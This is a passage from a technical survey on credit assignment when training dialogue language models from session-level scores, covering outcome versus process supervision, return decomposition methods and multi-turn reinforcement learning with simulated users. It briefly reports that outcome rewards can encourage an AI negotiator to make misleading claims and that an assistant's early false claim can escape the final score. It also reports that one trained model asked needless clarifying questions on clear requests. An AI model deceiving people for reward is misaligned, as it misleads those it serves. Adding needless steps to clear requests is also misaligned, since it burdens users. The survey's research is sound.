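Several later results seem less favourable to outcome supervision, although some only work out the size of the factor that Jia and colleagues left open. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, let each step's reward range from 0 to 1. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best total, a learner with good coverage and one noisy score per session needs about $T^4/\varepsilon^2$ sessions, and in the worst case no method can do better. For step rewards, the known lower bound is $T^3/\varepsilon^2$. If some method attains that bound, learning from a single score takes $T$ times as many sessions, the same factor of 80 as in the linear example. Their hard case is a simple chain with two actions per step and no randomness in what each action leads to, so the gap comes from combining all the rewards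 into one number. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, reports a slightly smaller gap, proportional to $T/\log T$, for reasoning chains without redundant steps.

The theorem assumes that the final score is a sum of the rewards for each step. If it isn't, the gap can become exponential. Ren and Xie also studied tasks in which a session succeeds only if every step is right. Suppose that each of 20 steps has one right and one wrong action, and that the recorded policy chose at random. Only about one session in a million would succeed, and the rest would score 0 whether they contained one mistake or twenty. With labels on the steps, a single session would reveal all the right actions. If the recorded policy had instead got 95% of the steps right, 36% of its sessions would succeed, and comparing them with the failures would be much more informative.

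In some problems, the gap is exponential even with only two steps. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that collect their own data. When a few well-chosen distributions of data could cover everything the policies might do, outcome supervision needed at most about $T$ times as many sessions as a standard method with step rewards. They also constructed a two-step problem with $d$ features that doesn't meet this condition. It takes about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ sessions with step rewards, but exponentially many in $d$ with only their sum. The learner with step rewards succeeds by using their mathematical form, which is lost when the two rewards are added. The researchers also found that a learner can get stuck if it fits a reward function first and then explores with it, because it may never visit the states that would correct the function.

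*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) covers processes that end in success or failure and in which later steps blur the difference between good and bad earlier ones. If each later step preserves at most a share $\eta$ of a statistical measure of this difference, the number of sessions needed to judge a step grows exponentially with its distance from the end. For a step 79 places before the end, with the measure starting at 0.1, a developer needs at least 33,000 sessions to tell a good step from a bad one with a combined error rate of 10% if $\eta$ is 0.9, and at least about 14 trillion if $\eta$ is 0.7.

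Emadi places these processes outside the theorem because coverage gets exponentially worse as they get longer. But the bound also means that a policy loses almost nothing by getting the early step wrong, since with $\eta=0.7$ that step changes the chance of success by at most about one in eight million. This is more worrying when a step matters for its own sake. If an assistant makes a false claim early on and the customer never notices, the final score will not reflect it, so someone has to check the turn itself.

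### Experiments on mathematical reasoning

The best-known experiment is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People marked the steps of solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake, which produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60. For comparison, the researchers also trained an outcome reward model to predict whether the final answer was right.

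The researchers sampled many solutions to each test problem and used each reward model to pick one. The process model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, more than the outcome model or a majority vote among the solutions. On 234 newer exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, the success rates were 72.9% for the process model, 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

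The two models had different training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The process model was trained mainly on convincing wrong solutions, while the outcome model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, chosen at random. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using labels from the large process model instead of from people. Process labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size. Outcome labels from the large model worked better than checking the final answer, because wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer.

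This experiment shows that step labels produce a better reward model for choosing among finished solutions, but the researchers didn't use either reward model to train a policy. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found that the two kinds of supervision gave similar results on easier school maths.

Since then, developers have had much success training models with outcome rewards. Jia and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, as an example. In the 2026 test, dense rewards brought no gain at equal training time, but that time included computing the rewards, so the result doesn't contradict the 2023 finding.

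*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a final label can be enough. Suppose a model writes out its thoughts about a solution and then predicts whether the outcome is correct. If it can't predict well without following the steps, rewarding correct predictions also teaches it to check them. This fails if the prediction is trivial, if training doesn't make the predictions accurate, or if the outcome depends only loosely on whether the steps are right.

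Even developers who have a score for each step may not use those scores to give steps separate credit. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate computers, averages an agent's step scores and combines the average with a score for the whole attempt. Every step of that attempt then gets the same credit in training. The paper leaves separate credit for each step to future work.

### What changes in a conversation

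The theorem's coverage condition is the hardest part to apply to dialogue. The proof needs many sessions to pass through the same state, but in a dialogue the state includes everything said so far, so after a few turns hardly any two sessions share one. Jia and colleagues point out the same problem for language models that treat each token as an action, because the last state contains the whole sequence and coverage of single steps becomes coverage of whole sessions. With a ratio of $10^{24}$, the guarantee is useless. Guarantees for step rewards that rely on the same ratio fail too, so this isn't evidence that turn labels would do better. A developer could restore the guarantee by assuming that a short summary of the conversation, such as whether the problem is solved and how annoyed the customer is, determines what happens next, but the summary might leave out something that matters.

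In maths, a program can also grade any number of solutions against a known answer. A conversation about a broken grinder has no such answer, so a person has to score each one. Estimating an advantage would require returning the same customer to the middle of the conversation repeatedly, which developers can only approximate with a simulated customer.

Mistakes also affect a conversation differently from a maths solution. Lightman and colleagues could stop labelling at the first error because a solution with one wrong step is already wrong. In the grinder conversation, the assistant recovered from its unhelpful second turn and still got 4 out of 5. It would be wrong to treat the session as a failure because of that turn, but simply adding up the scores for each turn might be wrong too, since the later turns were useful partly because they repaired the damage.

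The final score is also less reliable than a check on a maths answer, because two customers can rate the same conversation differently, and chance variation in a customer's replies adds more noise. A new policy will also prompt replies that don't appear in the recorded sessions, so the old scores are of little use for predicting how those conversations would end.

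## Dividing a session score among the turns

Developers who have only session scores but want to train on single turns have to divide each score into a reward for every turn. Reinforcement learning researchers call this return decomposition, because the return is the total reward of a session. Many divisions add up to the same total, so each algorithm needs a way to choose one.

### Equal shares

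The simplest rule gives every turn the same credit. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) use a version called iterative relative credit refinement (IRCR) in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*. They rescale the final scores so that the lowest seen so far is 0 and the highest is 1. Each step then gets the average rescaled score of all the sessions that contain it. If the recorded scores run from 1 to 5, the grinder conversation's 4 becomes 0.75, and all six turns get that credit, including the unhelpful refund message.

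Averaging can separate good steps from bad ones when the same steps occur in many sessions. In one experiment, an agent crossed a 50-by-50 grid and received its only reward at the end, based on its distance from the goal. Its paths overlapped so often that averaging produced sensible rewards along the route to the goal. Conversations rarely repeat exactly the same context, so a neural network would have to average over similar turns instead.

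Even with plenty of data, an average can't distinguish a turn that causes high scores from one that merely accompanies them. If satisfied customers are more likely to stay until the end, the assistant's farewells will get high rewards.

### Differences between successive predictions

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to predict the final score after every step. The reward for a step is the change in the prediction. The table applies both rules to the grinder conversation, using invented predictions. To make the rules easier to compare, it uses equal shares of one sixth of the score instead of IRCR's rescaled averages.

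| Turn | Equal share | Predicted score after the turn | Change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks for the order number | 0.67 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2. Tells her to return the grinder | 0.67 | 2.9 | −0.6 |
| 3. Finds the lid in stock | 0.67 | 3.6 | +0.7 |
| 4. Says the warranty covers it | 0.67 | 4.0 | +0.4 |
| 5. Confirms the delivery | 0.67 | 4.2 | +0.2 |
| 6. Wishes her a good day | 0.67 | 4.2 | 0 |
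| Correction at the end | none | | −0.2 |
| Total | 4 | | 4 |

The first turn gets 3.5 because the predictions start from zero. Most of this is the score of an average session rather than the effect of asking for an order number. The last prediction is 0.2 too high, so the method adds a correction of −0.2 after the final turn to make the total equal the real score.

With perfect predictions, the reward for each turn is the turn's change in the expected score, plus a shift due to any luck in the customer's message just before it. If she was more irritated after turn 2 than the network expected, the reward for turn 3 is lower, even though turn 2 provoked her. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that, with perfect predictions, the average shift depends only on the context. It is therefore the same for every possible response in turn 3 and doesn't affect which one looks best.

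Real predictions contain errors, which can create false rewards. To limit these false rewards, the researchers used an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it. Two successive predictions rely on nearly the same memory, so their errors tend to be similar and largely cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other.

A network can also learn to rely on late clues. If the customer ends by writing that the assistant has been wonderful, that message predicts a high score better than the turns that earned it, so it may get the credit for the new lid. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem. They address it by giving the network the changes between successive states instead of the full states, so that a late state can't summarize everything before it. That would not fully solve the problem in a conversation, because the customer's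 praise is itself a change.

### Regression on random subsets of turns

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, fit a reward function to the session totals, but they compute rewards for only a random subset of the steps at a time. For a session with $T$ turns, a score of $R$ and a random subset $I$ of $K$ turns, the loss of randomized return decomposition (RRD) is

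$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RRD}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{sessions}}\,\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\Big(R-\frac{T}{K}\sum_{t\in I} r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\right].$$

The factor $T/K$ scales the subset's sum up to the whole session. Suppose the program draws turns 2 and 5 of the six-turn grinder conversation, and the network currently gives them −0.5 and 1.5. Their sum is 1, and multiplying by 6/2 gives an estimate of 3 for the session. The actual score was 4, so the squared error is 1. Using subsets saves a lot of computation in long sessions.

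It also changes which division has the lowest loss. Ren and colleagues proved that their loss equals the ordinary squared error of the total plus a penalty, which for a single session is

$$T^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the rewards within the session. Earlier we divided a score of 6 among three turns as (2, 2, 2), (6, 0, 0) and (10, −7, 3), and all three had an ordinary loss of zero. With $K=2$, the penalties are 0, 18 and 109.5, so RRD prefers the equal division. With $K=1$, the network has to reconstruct the whole score from any single turn, and the best it can do is to give each turn the average equal share of the sessions that contain it. With $K=T$, the penalty disappears.

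The preference for even rewards makes the problem easier to solve, but it isn't based on anything that happened in the conversation. Ren and colleagues call the problem "ill-posed" without it, because there are far fewer scores than steps. They tested RRD on simulated robots that moved for up to 1,000 steps and received one reward at the end. RRD generally beat IRCR and RUDDER, and the penalty for uneven rewards helped in most tasks. The final reward in these tasks was the sum of the rewards for each step, but a customer's rating may not be a sum of rewards for each turn.

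Ratings also don't grow with the length of a conversation. If an 80-turn session and a 160-turn session both score 80 out of 100, the average share per turn is 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A network trained on both will tend to give higher rewards to turns that are typical of short conversations, even if people enjoyed the long ones just as much. Every method that makes the shares add up to the score has this problem.

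### The listener's expression as a hint

Lee and colleagues added information about individual turns in GELI, the method they published in 2024. The CANDOR conversations come with video, so a classifier can label the listener's facial expression in response to each turn. The hint $h_t$ is 1 if the expression is happy and 0 otherwise. The reward function then has to fit both the session score and the hints:

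$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GELI}}=w\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RRD}}+(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h_t-r(s_t,a_t))^2\big],$$

where $w$ sets the balance between them. Suppose a session has three turns and a score of 2, and the listener looks happy after the first and third. The rewards (1, 0, 1) fit both the score and the hints, while (2, 0, 0) fits only the score.

The reward function takes only text as input, so it has to learn from the wording which turns tend to make people look happy. It consists of BART, a 406-million-parameter language model that others had fine-tuned to summarise conversations, and some additional layers. Lee and colleagues then used its rewards to train the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 by reinforcement learning.

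A listener's happy expression is only weak evidence that the speaker's turn was good. Annotators read the text and judged whether the speaker's next turn would make the listener feel positive. On average, they rated turns that had drawn a happy expression only 0.087 higher than the others, though the difference was statistically significant.

The hints nevertheless improved the policy. Crowd workers read a conversation and several possible responses, and picked all those that met a given criterion. For emotional connection, they picked GELI's responses 39.7% of the time, compared with 30.7% for Llama 2 without further training and 21.3% for a policy trained with RRD alone. As expected from its penalty, RRD's rewards varied little from turn to turn, with a variance of 0.023 compared with 0.078 for GELI.

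### A language model that divides the score

GELI needs a hand-written rule that turns expressions into hints. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* replaces this rule with a language model, in a method called LLM-GELI. It has three steps:

1. OpenAI's o3-mini receives a whole transcript and the listener's score out of 100, with an instruction to divide the score among the other speaker's turns. It can give a turn a positive share, a negative share or zero. The prompt says that the shares must add up to the score, but nothing else enforces this.
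2. BART learns to predict each share from the turn and the text before it, by minimising the squared error.
3. Llama 2 writes new responses to recorded contexts, BART scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual penalty limits drift from the original model.

The second step is necessary because o3-mini judges a turn using the listener's reply and how the conversation ended, but nobody replies to the responses that Llama 2 writes during training. BART therefore learns to predict, from a turn and the conversation before it, what share of the score such a turn usually gets.

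The researchers also tested a version in which o3-mini receives descriptions of the listener's behaviour during each turn. A program takes 16 measurements, including pitch, loudness, gaze, nods, smiles and the probabilities of eight facial expressions. It averages them over the turn and adds them to the transcript in words.

In one conversation, a speaker asked whether the other person had finished college. The question received a neutral or slightly positive share in the text-only version, but a clearly negative one in the version with listener cues. The researchers suggest that the listener may have looked or sounded uncomfortable. They also acknowledge that small changes to the prompt can change the shares considerably, and that o3-mini may misjudge conversations that follow unfamiliar cultural conventions.

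### Accurate totals and doubtful shares

The table gives the main results on CANDOR. The first column of numbers gives the squared difference between the session score and the sum of the predicted rewards, averaged over sessions. The next gives the average reward for turns that drew a happy expression, minus the average for all other turns. The last gives how often 300 crowd workers, in a new round of ratings, picked the resulting policy's response for emotional connection. The researchers trained each reward function and each policy only once.

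| Method | Error of the total | Reward gap by expression | Picked for connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no further training | not applicable | not applicable | 20.7% |
| Always predicting the mean score | 245.5 | 0 | not tested |
| IRCR | 394.0 | 0.008 | not tested |
| RUDDER | 285.7 | 0.003 | not tested |
| RRD with 32 turns per subset | 172.2 | 0.007 | 2.7% (subset size not given) |
| Facial expressions alone | 1,546.2 | 0.256 | 12.7% |
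| GELI (RRD and expressions) | 176.9 | 0.063 | 27.0% |
| LLM-GELI, text only | 24.98 | −0.001 | 23.7% |
| LLM-GELI with listener cues | 24.32 | 0.012 | 25.0% |

Taking square roots puts the errors on the same 100-point scale as the session scores. The text-only version of LLM-GELI is typically off by 5 points, RRD by 13 and a constant guess by almost 16. IRCR and RUDDER did worse than the constant guess, so their rewards probably carried little information about the session scores. However, IRCR isn't designed to produce an accurate total.

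Predicting the session score accurately is not enough to train a good policy. RRD and GELI predict it with nearly the same error, but crowd workers picked responses from the policy trained with GELI ten times as often. The policy trained with RRD gave odd replies, one of which opened with "\*blinks nervously\*". Part of the reason may be that RRD gave nearly every turn a similar reward. The training software also normalised the rewards, which can magnify small accidental differences between them.

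LLM-GELI's small error calls for even more caution, because the researchers gave o3-mini the score and told it to make the shares add up to that number. The total of o3-mini's shares therefore tests little more than arithmetic. BART is never given the score, so its total would be a real test. If the error of 24.98 is BART's on unseen conversations, the text alone explains about 90% of the variation in how people said they felt, compared with 30% for RRD. That would be remarkable, since the scores also reflect tone of voice and people's mood before the call.

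The researchers trained on 360 conversations and set aside 40 for testing, but they don't say which set they used to measure the errors. Their figures for the older methods match those in the 2024 paper, which used 500 conversations for training and 50 for testing. The old and new errors therefore don't appear to have been measured on the same set of conversations, and we can't tell how much of the improvement would remain on new ones.

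The expression column is also hard to interpret. GELI was trained on these expressions, so it naturally does better on this measure. The text-only version of LLM-GELI did not give higher rewards to turns that pleased the listener, even though annotators who read only the text could detect a slight difference between those turns and others. Adding listener cues raised the gap in reward to 0.012, only 0.004 above the best method trained on session scores alone.

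The human ratings are better evidence that the shares are useful, because they test the policy trained on those shares. LLM-GELI improved on untrained Llama 2 in most respects, and one of its two versions came first on six of the nine criteria. Crowd workers found 21.7% of responses from the version with listener cues interesting, compared with 19.3% for GELI and 8.7% for untrained Llama 2. They found 94.7% sensible, compared with 87.0% for GELI.

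GELI still scored higher than the version with cues on connection, on making the user feel positive and on whether people would talk to the model again. Its lead on connection was small compared with the variation between the three sets of test contexts (a standard deviation of 4.6 points for GELI and 2.2 for the version with cues). On positive feelings, which the session score measures, the version with cues scored 23.3%, barely above untrained Llama 2's 22.0%.

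Results on other datasets were mixed. On SODA, a set of conversations written by GPT-3.5, the text-only version scored lower on connection than Llama 2 without further training (4.7% against 6.0%), while the version with cues scored 7.7%. On ESConv, a set of emotional-support conversations between people, the text-only version scored 28.1% and the version with cues 31.9%. Both beat Llama 2 (17.0%) but not GELI (35.1%). The share of sensible responses fell from 92.0% for Llama 2 to 83.0% for the text-only version and 77.0% for the version with cues.

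All these ratings are of single responses to existing conversations, so they don't show whether people would give higher session scores after talking to the trained models.

### Language models as credit assigners elsewhere

Other projects use language models to assign credit. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* cites CALM, a 2024 method in which a language model recognises when an agent has reached a subgoal and gives it an extra reward. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to role-played conversations in which two language models pursue private goals, for example in a negotiation. A language model scores how well one of the speakers achieved its goal. GPT-4o then reads the finished conversation and gives each of that speaker's turns an attribution between 0 and 1. Each turn's reward is its attribution times the score, so if the conversation scored 9 out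 of 10, a turn with an attribution of 0.5 gets 4.5. Unlike in LLM-GELI, the rewards don't have to add up to the score.

Yu and colleagues also compute such rewards for six other qualities, including how well a turn maintains the relationship. They rescale the rewards for each quality to run from 0 to 1 before combining them. If they do this within each conversation, as their formula seems to require, the conversation's score cancels out, and turns from failed conversations get as much reward as turns from successful ones. For example, attributions of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 become 0, 0.5 and 1 whether the conversation scored 9 or 3. Rescaling across many conversations together would avoid this.

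As in LLM-GELI, a reward model learns to predict the rewards from earlier text alone, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on single turns. The policy scored 8.31 for achieving its goals across all tasks and 7.17 on the hard ones, better than earlier methods. But language models supplied both the training rewards and the goal scores, so any bias they share could inflate the result. Rewarding turns for their effect on the outcome can also encourage bad behaviour. Yu and colleagues mention that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better deal.

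*SAVOIR* (2026) uses simulation to work out what each turn contributed. It treats the speaker's turns as members of a group and divides the result among them using the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. A member's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that member joins the group, taken over every possible order of joining. To find the value of a set of turns, a program reconstructs the conversation with only those turns and the other person's replies to them. Two language models then continue it to the end, and the program averages the final scores. The credit therefore depends on what a turn makes possible later as well as on how it looks at the time.

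But leaving turns out can create misleading conversations. In the earlier example of the grinder that wouldn't start, the assistant asked whether the motor hummed and then gave the right repair instructions. The expected score was 3 at the start and 4 after the question, and the session scored 4. Without the question, the same instructions would look like a lucky guess, and customers scored such guesses 5. Adding the question first therefore raises the score by 1 (from 3 to 4), while adding it after the instructions lowers the score by 1 (from 5 to 4), so its Shapley value is 0. The instructions get all the credit, even though the assistant could give them reliably only because it had asked. Such a method may undervalue questions that gather information.

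### Testing a division against known causes

Yu and colleagues support their attributions by showing that different language models largely agree on them, with rank correlations above 0.7. But different models can make the same mistakes, as studies of language-model judges have found. A stricter test requires sessions in which the researchers know what caused the score.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues built tasks of this kind to test RUDDER. In one, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two affect its total reward. The right pair loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns just 50 immediately. RUDDER learned the right moves far faster than the other methods tested. This is evidence that it credited the right moves, although the researchers measured how quickly the agent learned and did not compare each reward with the correct one.

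Researchers could test language models in a similar way with a simulated customer who scores conversations by a hidden rule, such as taking off a point whenever the assistant asks for the same information twice. The model would receive the transcript and the score but not the rule, and they would check whether it assigned smaller shares of the score to the turns that lost points. Some of the rules should reward turns that annoy the customer at first but help later. Otherwise a model could pass by rating how pleasant each turn looks.

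## Training on the outcome of whole conversations

Developers don't have to divide a recorded score among the turns if the policy can hold new conversations during training. The policy tries out different turns, and a person or a model judges how each conversation ends. Individual turns don't need labels, but the policy needs a user to talk to, and in most experiments another language model plays that role.

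### Preferences between conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) extended the preference game from single responses to dialogue. Two policies each hold a whole conversation from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates the chance that the first conversation is better. The aim is again a Nash equilibrium, now with a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

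The method has to turn a verdict on a conversation into an update for each turn. Suppose the assistant writes turn $a$ in context $s$ and the current policy writes the remaining turns. $Q(s,a)$ is the average chance that this conversation beats another one by the same policy, minus the drift penalties still to come. The ideal update after round $k$ is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)^{\beta\eta}\,\pi_k(a\mid s)^{1-\beta\eta}\,e^{\eta Q(s,a)},$$

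where $\beta$ is the penalty weight and $\eta$ the size of the step. Suppose the policy and the reference model both offer the grinder customer a new lid half of the time and a refund otherwise. If conversations with a lid offer win 65% of comparisons and those with a refund win 35%, an update with $\eta=1$ raises the share of lid offers to about 57%, ignoring the penalties.

Shani and colleagues proved that the latest policy approaches the equilibrium, whereas the theorem for SPPO covers only the average of all the policies so far. Their result is stronger because the penalty keeps pulling the policy back towards the reference model. The proof assumes exact values of $Q$. In practice, a second network estimates how well the conversation will turn out from each context, and training compares the actual result with this estimate. This also reduces the effect of luck, which is a problem for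 DPO on whole sessions. After an irritated reply from the user, the estimate is already lower, so training doesn't penalise the assistant's later turns for that reply.

In the main experiment, a teacher model explained school subjects to a student model that preferred a certain way of learning. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences between lessons. The researchers compared the method with two kinds of training on single turns. In one, a judge compared two versions of a turn and was told to consider the effect on the whole conversation. In the other, a program continued both versions to the end and the judge compared the finished conversations. The table shows how often each policy trained on whole conversations won.

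| Trained on whole conversations | Against supervised fine-tuning | Against judged turns | Against continued turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a Bradley-Terry reward | 78.8% | 60.1% | 59.2% |
| Self-play | 90.9% | 60.8% | 60.4% |
| Self-play against a mixture with the reference model | 90.7% | 64.6% | 63.4% |

A small language model judged these comparisons. When Gemini Ultra judged policies with 3 billion parameters, the last method beat the one trained on judged turns more than 93% of the time. But Gemini Ultra had also supplied the training preferences, no humans were involved, and the policies were small even for 2024. The continued turns may also have done badly because their labels became outdated. Shani and colleagues point out that an estimate of where a turn leads becomes biased once the policy changes.

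Comparing conversations seems to work almost as well as scoring them. In a simulated car sale, self-play with preferences reached an average reward of 57.1, compared with 58.4 from training directly on the sale price.

### The same credit for every turn

Many newer methods do without the second network. They run several conversations from the same opening, score each one and subtract the group's average from each score. Every turn in a conversation then gets the same credit, which *Drowning in Routine* (2026) calls a trajectory-level advantage. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the best-known of these methods.

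*RTPO* (2026) argues that this number is not a valid measure of a single turn. Conversations with the same opening can be in very different states a few turns later, so the score mixes the effect of a turn with earlier differences and chance events in later turns. This is true of any one conversation, but over many conversations these other influences mostly cancel, because they don't depend on which response the policy chose in a given context. The shared credit is therefore noisy, but it still carries some information about each turn.

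Credit for a whole session, though noisy, can work better than badly designed credit for each turn. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with another model playing the user and the tools. The trained model scored 35.62 on multi-turn tasks with credit for whole sequences and 33.00 with separate credit for each turn. The two methods were within a point of each other on two other sets of tasks. The paper calls its turn-level design naive. The formula gives a credit of +0.5 to a turn with a reward of 0 and −0.55 to one with a reward of −0.1, so training encourages every neutral turn. *UserRL* (2025) describes a more sensible option, which credits each turn with the rewards that follow it and gives later rewards less weight.

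### Playing out two versions of a turn

Branching removes the influence of earlier turns by comparing two responses in the same context. Suppose the assistant can answer the message about the cracked lid by asking for the order number (opening A) or by explaining how to get a refund (opening B). A simulated customer continues the conversation four times from each opening and scores each continuation at the end.

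| Opening | Final scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: asks for the order number | 5, 4, 2, 5 | 4 |
| B: explains the refund | 3, 2, 5, 2 | 3 |

A wins, and a developer can give this pair to DPO like any other labelled comparison. The result would be less reliable with only one continuation each, because of the 16 ways to pair a score from A with one from B, B wins three and four are ties. Even with four continuations each, the standard error of the difference is 1, as large as the difference. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 would take about 64 continuations per opening. Training can tolerate some wrong labels if there are many pairs, but every pair requires several conversations.

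The computation needed also grows quickly with the length of the conversation. In a session with 80 assistant turns, playing out two versions of every turn to the end of the session, four times each, would mean generating about 25,000 more assistant turns, plus the simulated customer's replies.

Developers can also train on the size of the reward difference instead of only the winner. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that the 2024 method REFUEL does this by fitting the policy's log ratios to estimated differences in future reward.

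### JOSH: keeping only the branch that succeeds

Lattimer, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Rewards Can Self-Train Dialogue Agents*, save work by dropping most branches early. Their method, JOSH, is for assistants that call software tools, for example to search for trains or book a hotel. Each task has a list of correct calls, which share a total reward of 1 equally. The search works as follows:

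1. A simulated user opens the conversation, and the assistant writes two versions of its turn.
2. The simulated user replies to each version, and the assistant again writes two turns per branch. The number of branches grows from two to four to eight, and from then on each branch gets one response per turn.
3. When a turn makes a correct call, the program drops every other branch and continues from that turn.
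4. The search ends when the assistant has made all the correct calls or reaches the maximum number of turns.

In the grinder case, the assistant might have to look up the order and then book the delivery of a lid, with each call worth 0.5. It writes two first turns, one asking for the order number and the other explaining refunds. After the customer's replies, it writes four second turns. Only one of them, which follows the request for the order number, looks up the right order. The program keeps that branch, drops the other three and searches for the second call from there.

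Afterwards the program goes back along the successful path and marks each turn as good and its alternative as bad, unless the alternative also earned a reward. Asking for the order number is now marked as good and explaining refunds as bad, although nobody has judged either turn. The researchers trained on these marks with KTO, a method similar to DPO that doesn't need paired good and bad examples. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the good turns alone.

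A bad mark can be unfair, because the search may drop a branch too soon. The branch about refunds might have reached the right call one turn later. JOSH therefore favours conversations that reach the right call in few turns, which suits bookings but might not suit one that needs patience.

JOSH ran on 926 training tasks about travel and restaurants. Llama 3 8B made every correct call in 59% of test conversations after training, up from 34%. Fine-tuning on good turns alone reached 50%, and a standard reinforcement learning method reached 45% on the same tasks. GPT-4o mini, prompted to reason before acting, improved from 48% to 72%. GPT-4o, in its best set-up, gained only about one point because it already succeeded in 83%.

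The search was also affordable, costing around $100 with up to eight branches, and GPT-4o mini did equally well with four branches. Lattimer and colleagues also tested the trained Llama model with a different simulated user, guided by human transcripts. The model succeeded 38% of the time, up from 26% before training. The improvement therefore carried over to a new simulator, though the model still did much worse than with the simulator from training.

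JOSH depends on goals that a program can check during the conversation. The grinder customer's rating comes only at the end, so a search for high ratings couldn't drop branches early as JOSH does.

### CollabLLM: looking a few turns ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a turn by the average quality of the simulated conversations that follow it:

$$r(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{session})\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

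The session reward $R$ adds a measure of task success to a judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length. To limit computation, the program simulates only a few exchanges beyond the turn. Simulating two exchanges would reduce the 25,000 extra turns in the earlier example to about 1,250, but the reward would not reflect anything that happens after them.

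This reward is a Q-function, so summing it over a session can favour needlessly long conversations. But when the program only compares responses to the same context, as it does to make pairs for DPO, the responses' expected results differ by the same amount as their advantages.

In the experiments, GPT-4o mini played users who wanted help with a document, a program or a maths problem. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer in 11.0% of the maths conversations, or 12.5% when its prompt told it to ask questions. Training raised its accuracy to 16.5%. On the document task, rewards based on the next one to three exchanges worked better than rewards for the immediate response. Simulating new futures as the policy changed worked only slightly better than preparing all the pairs beforehand (16.5% instead of 15.5% in maths).

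The training also made the model ask too many questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, CollabLLM users were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original model and took 10.4% less time. This is better evidence than scores from simulated users. However, the study didn't include a model trained on immediate rewards, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from looking ahead.

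### Simulated users and real people

Suh and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same judges and session reward, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. For another, they fine-tuned that language model on human-written messages from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with chatbots.

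Training against the role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when people compared this assistant with the untrained one over at least five turns, they preferred it only 50.6% of the time. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained one. The study had 283 participants in total, all working on writing tasks.

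The researchers attribute the difference to role-playing models being too cooperative and predictable. Making the role-player larger didn't help significantly, but making the fine-tuned simulator larger did. Giving the role-player personas and real opening messages closed part of the gap on WildBench, a benchmark built from WildChat requests. People liked CollabLLM, which was trained with a role-player, so role-playing can be good enough for some purposes. But a rising score in simulation is weak evidence that people will like the resulting model.

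The study also suggests a use for recorded conversations that have no turn labels. A grinder company could fine-tune a simulated customer on its support transcripts and fit a second model to predict the session score from a finished conversation. The policy could then train on the predicted scores of new conversations, and nobody would have to label the turns in the old ones. Suh and colleagues tested only the first part, the simulated customer. Their session rewards came from judges, and a predictor fitted to old conversations might fail on the different conversations that a changed policy produces.

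### Mixing turn rewards and session rewards

Developers may also want to control single turns directly, for example to stop an assistant from repeating itself. If they add turn rewards to a session reward, the larger one can leave the other with little effect. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) therefore scales the two separately before adding them.

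Suppose session credit typically varies by 10 points and turn credit by 1. If a good turn (+1) occurs in a bad session (−10), the credits sum to −9. Dividing that by the typical size of the sum, about 10, gives −0.9, so the turn's credit has hardly made a difference. If the program instead divides each credit by its own typical size before adding them, the turn gets +1 and the session −1, and they cancel.

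Yang and colleagues used this method to train a sales agent for the Chinese company Meituan, with a simulator fine-tuned on real sales conversations. The session reward depended on whether the customer showed intent to buy and whether the agent broke any rules. The table shows results with simulated customers.

| Training | Conversion rate | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 22.23% | 59.11 |
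| GRPO | 22.88% | 65.40 |
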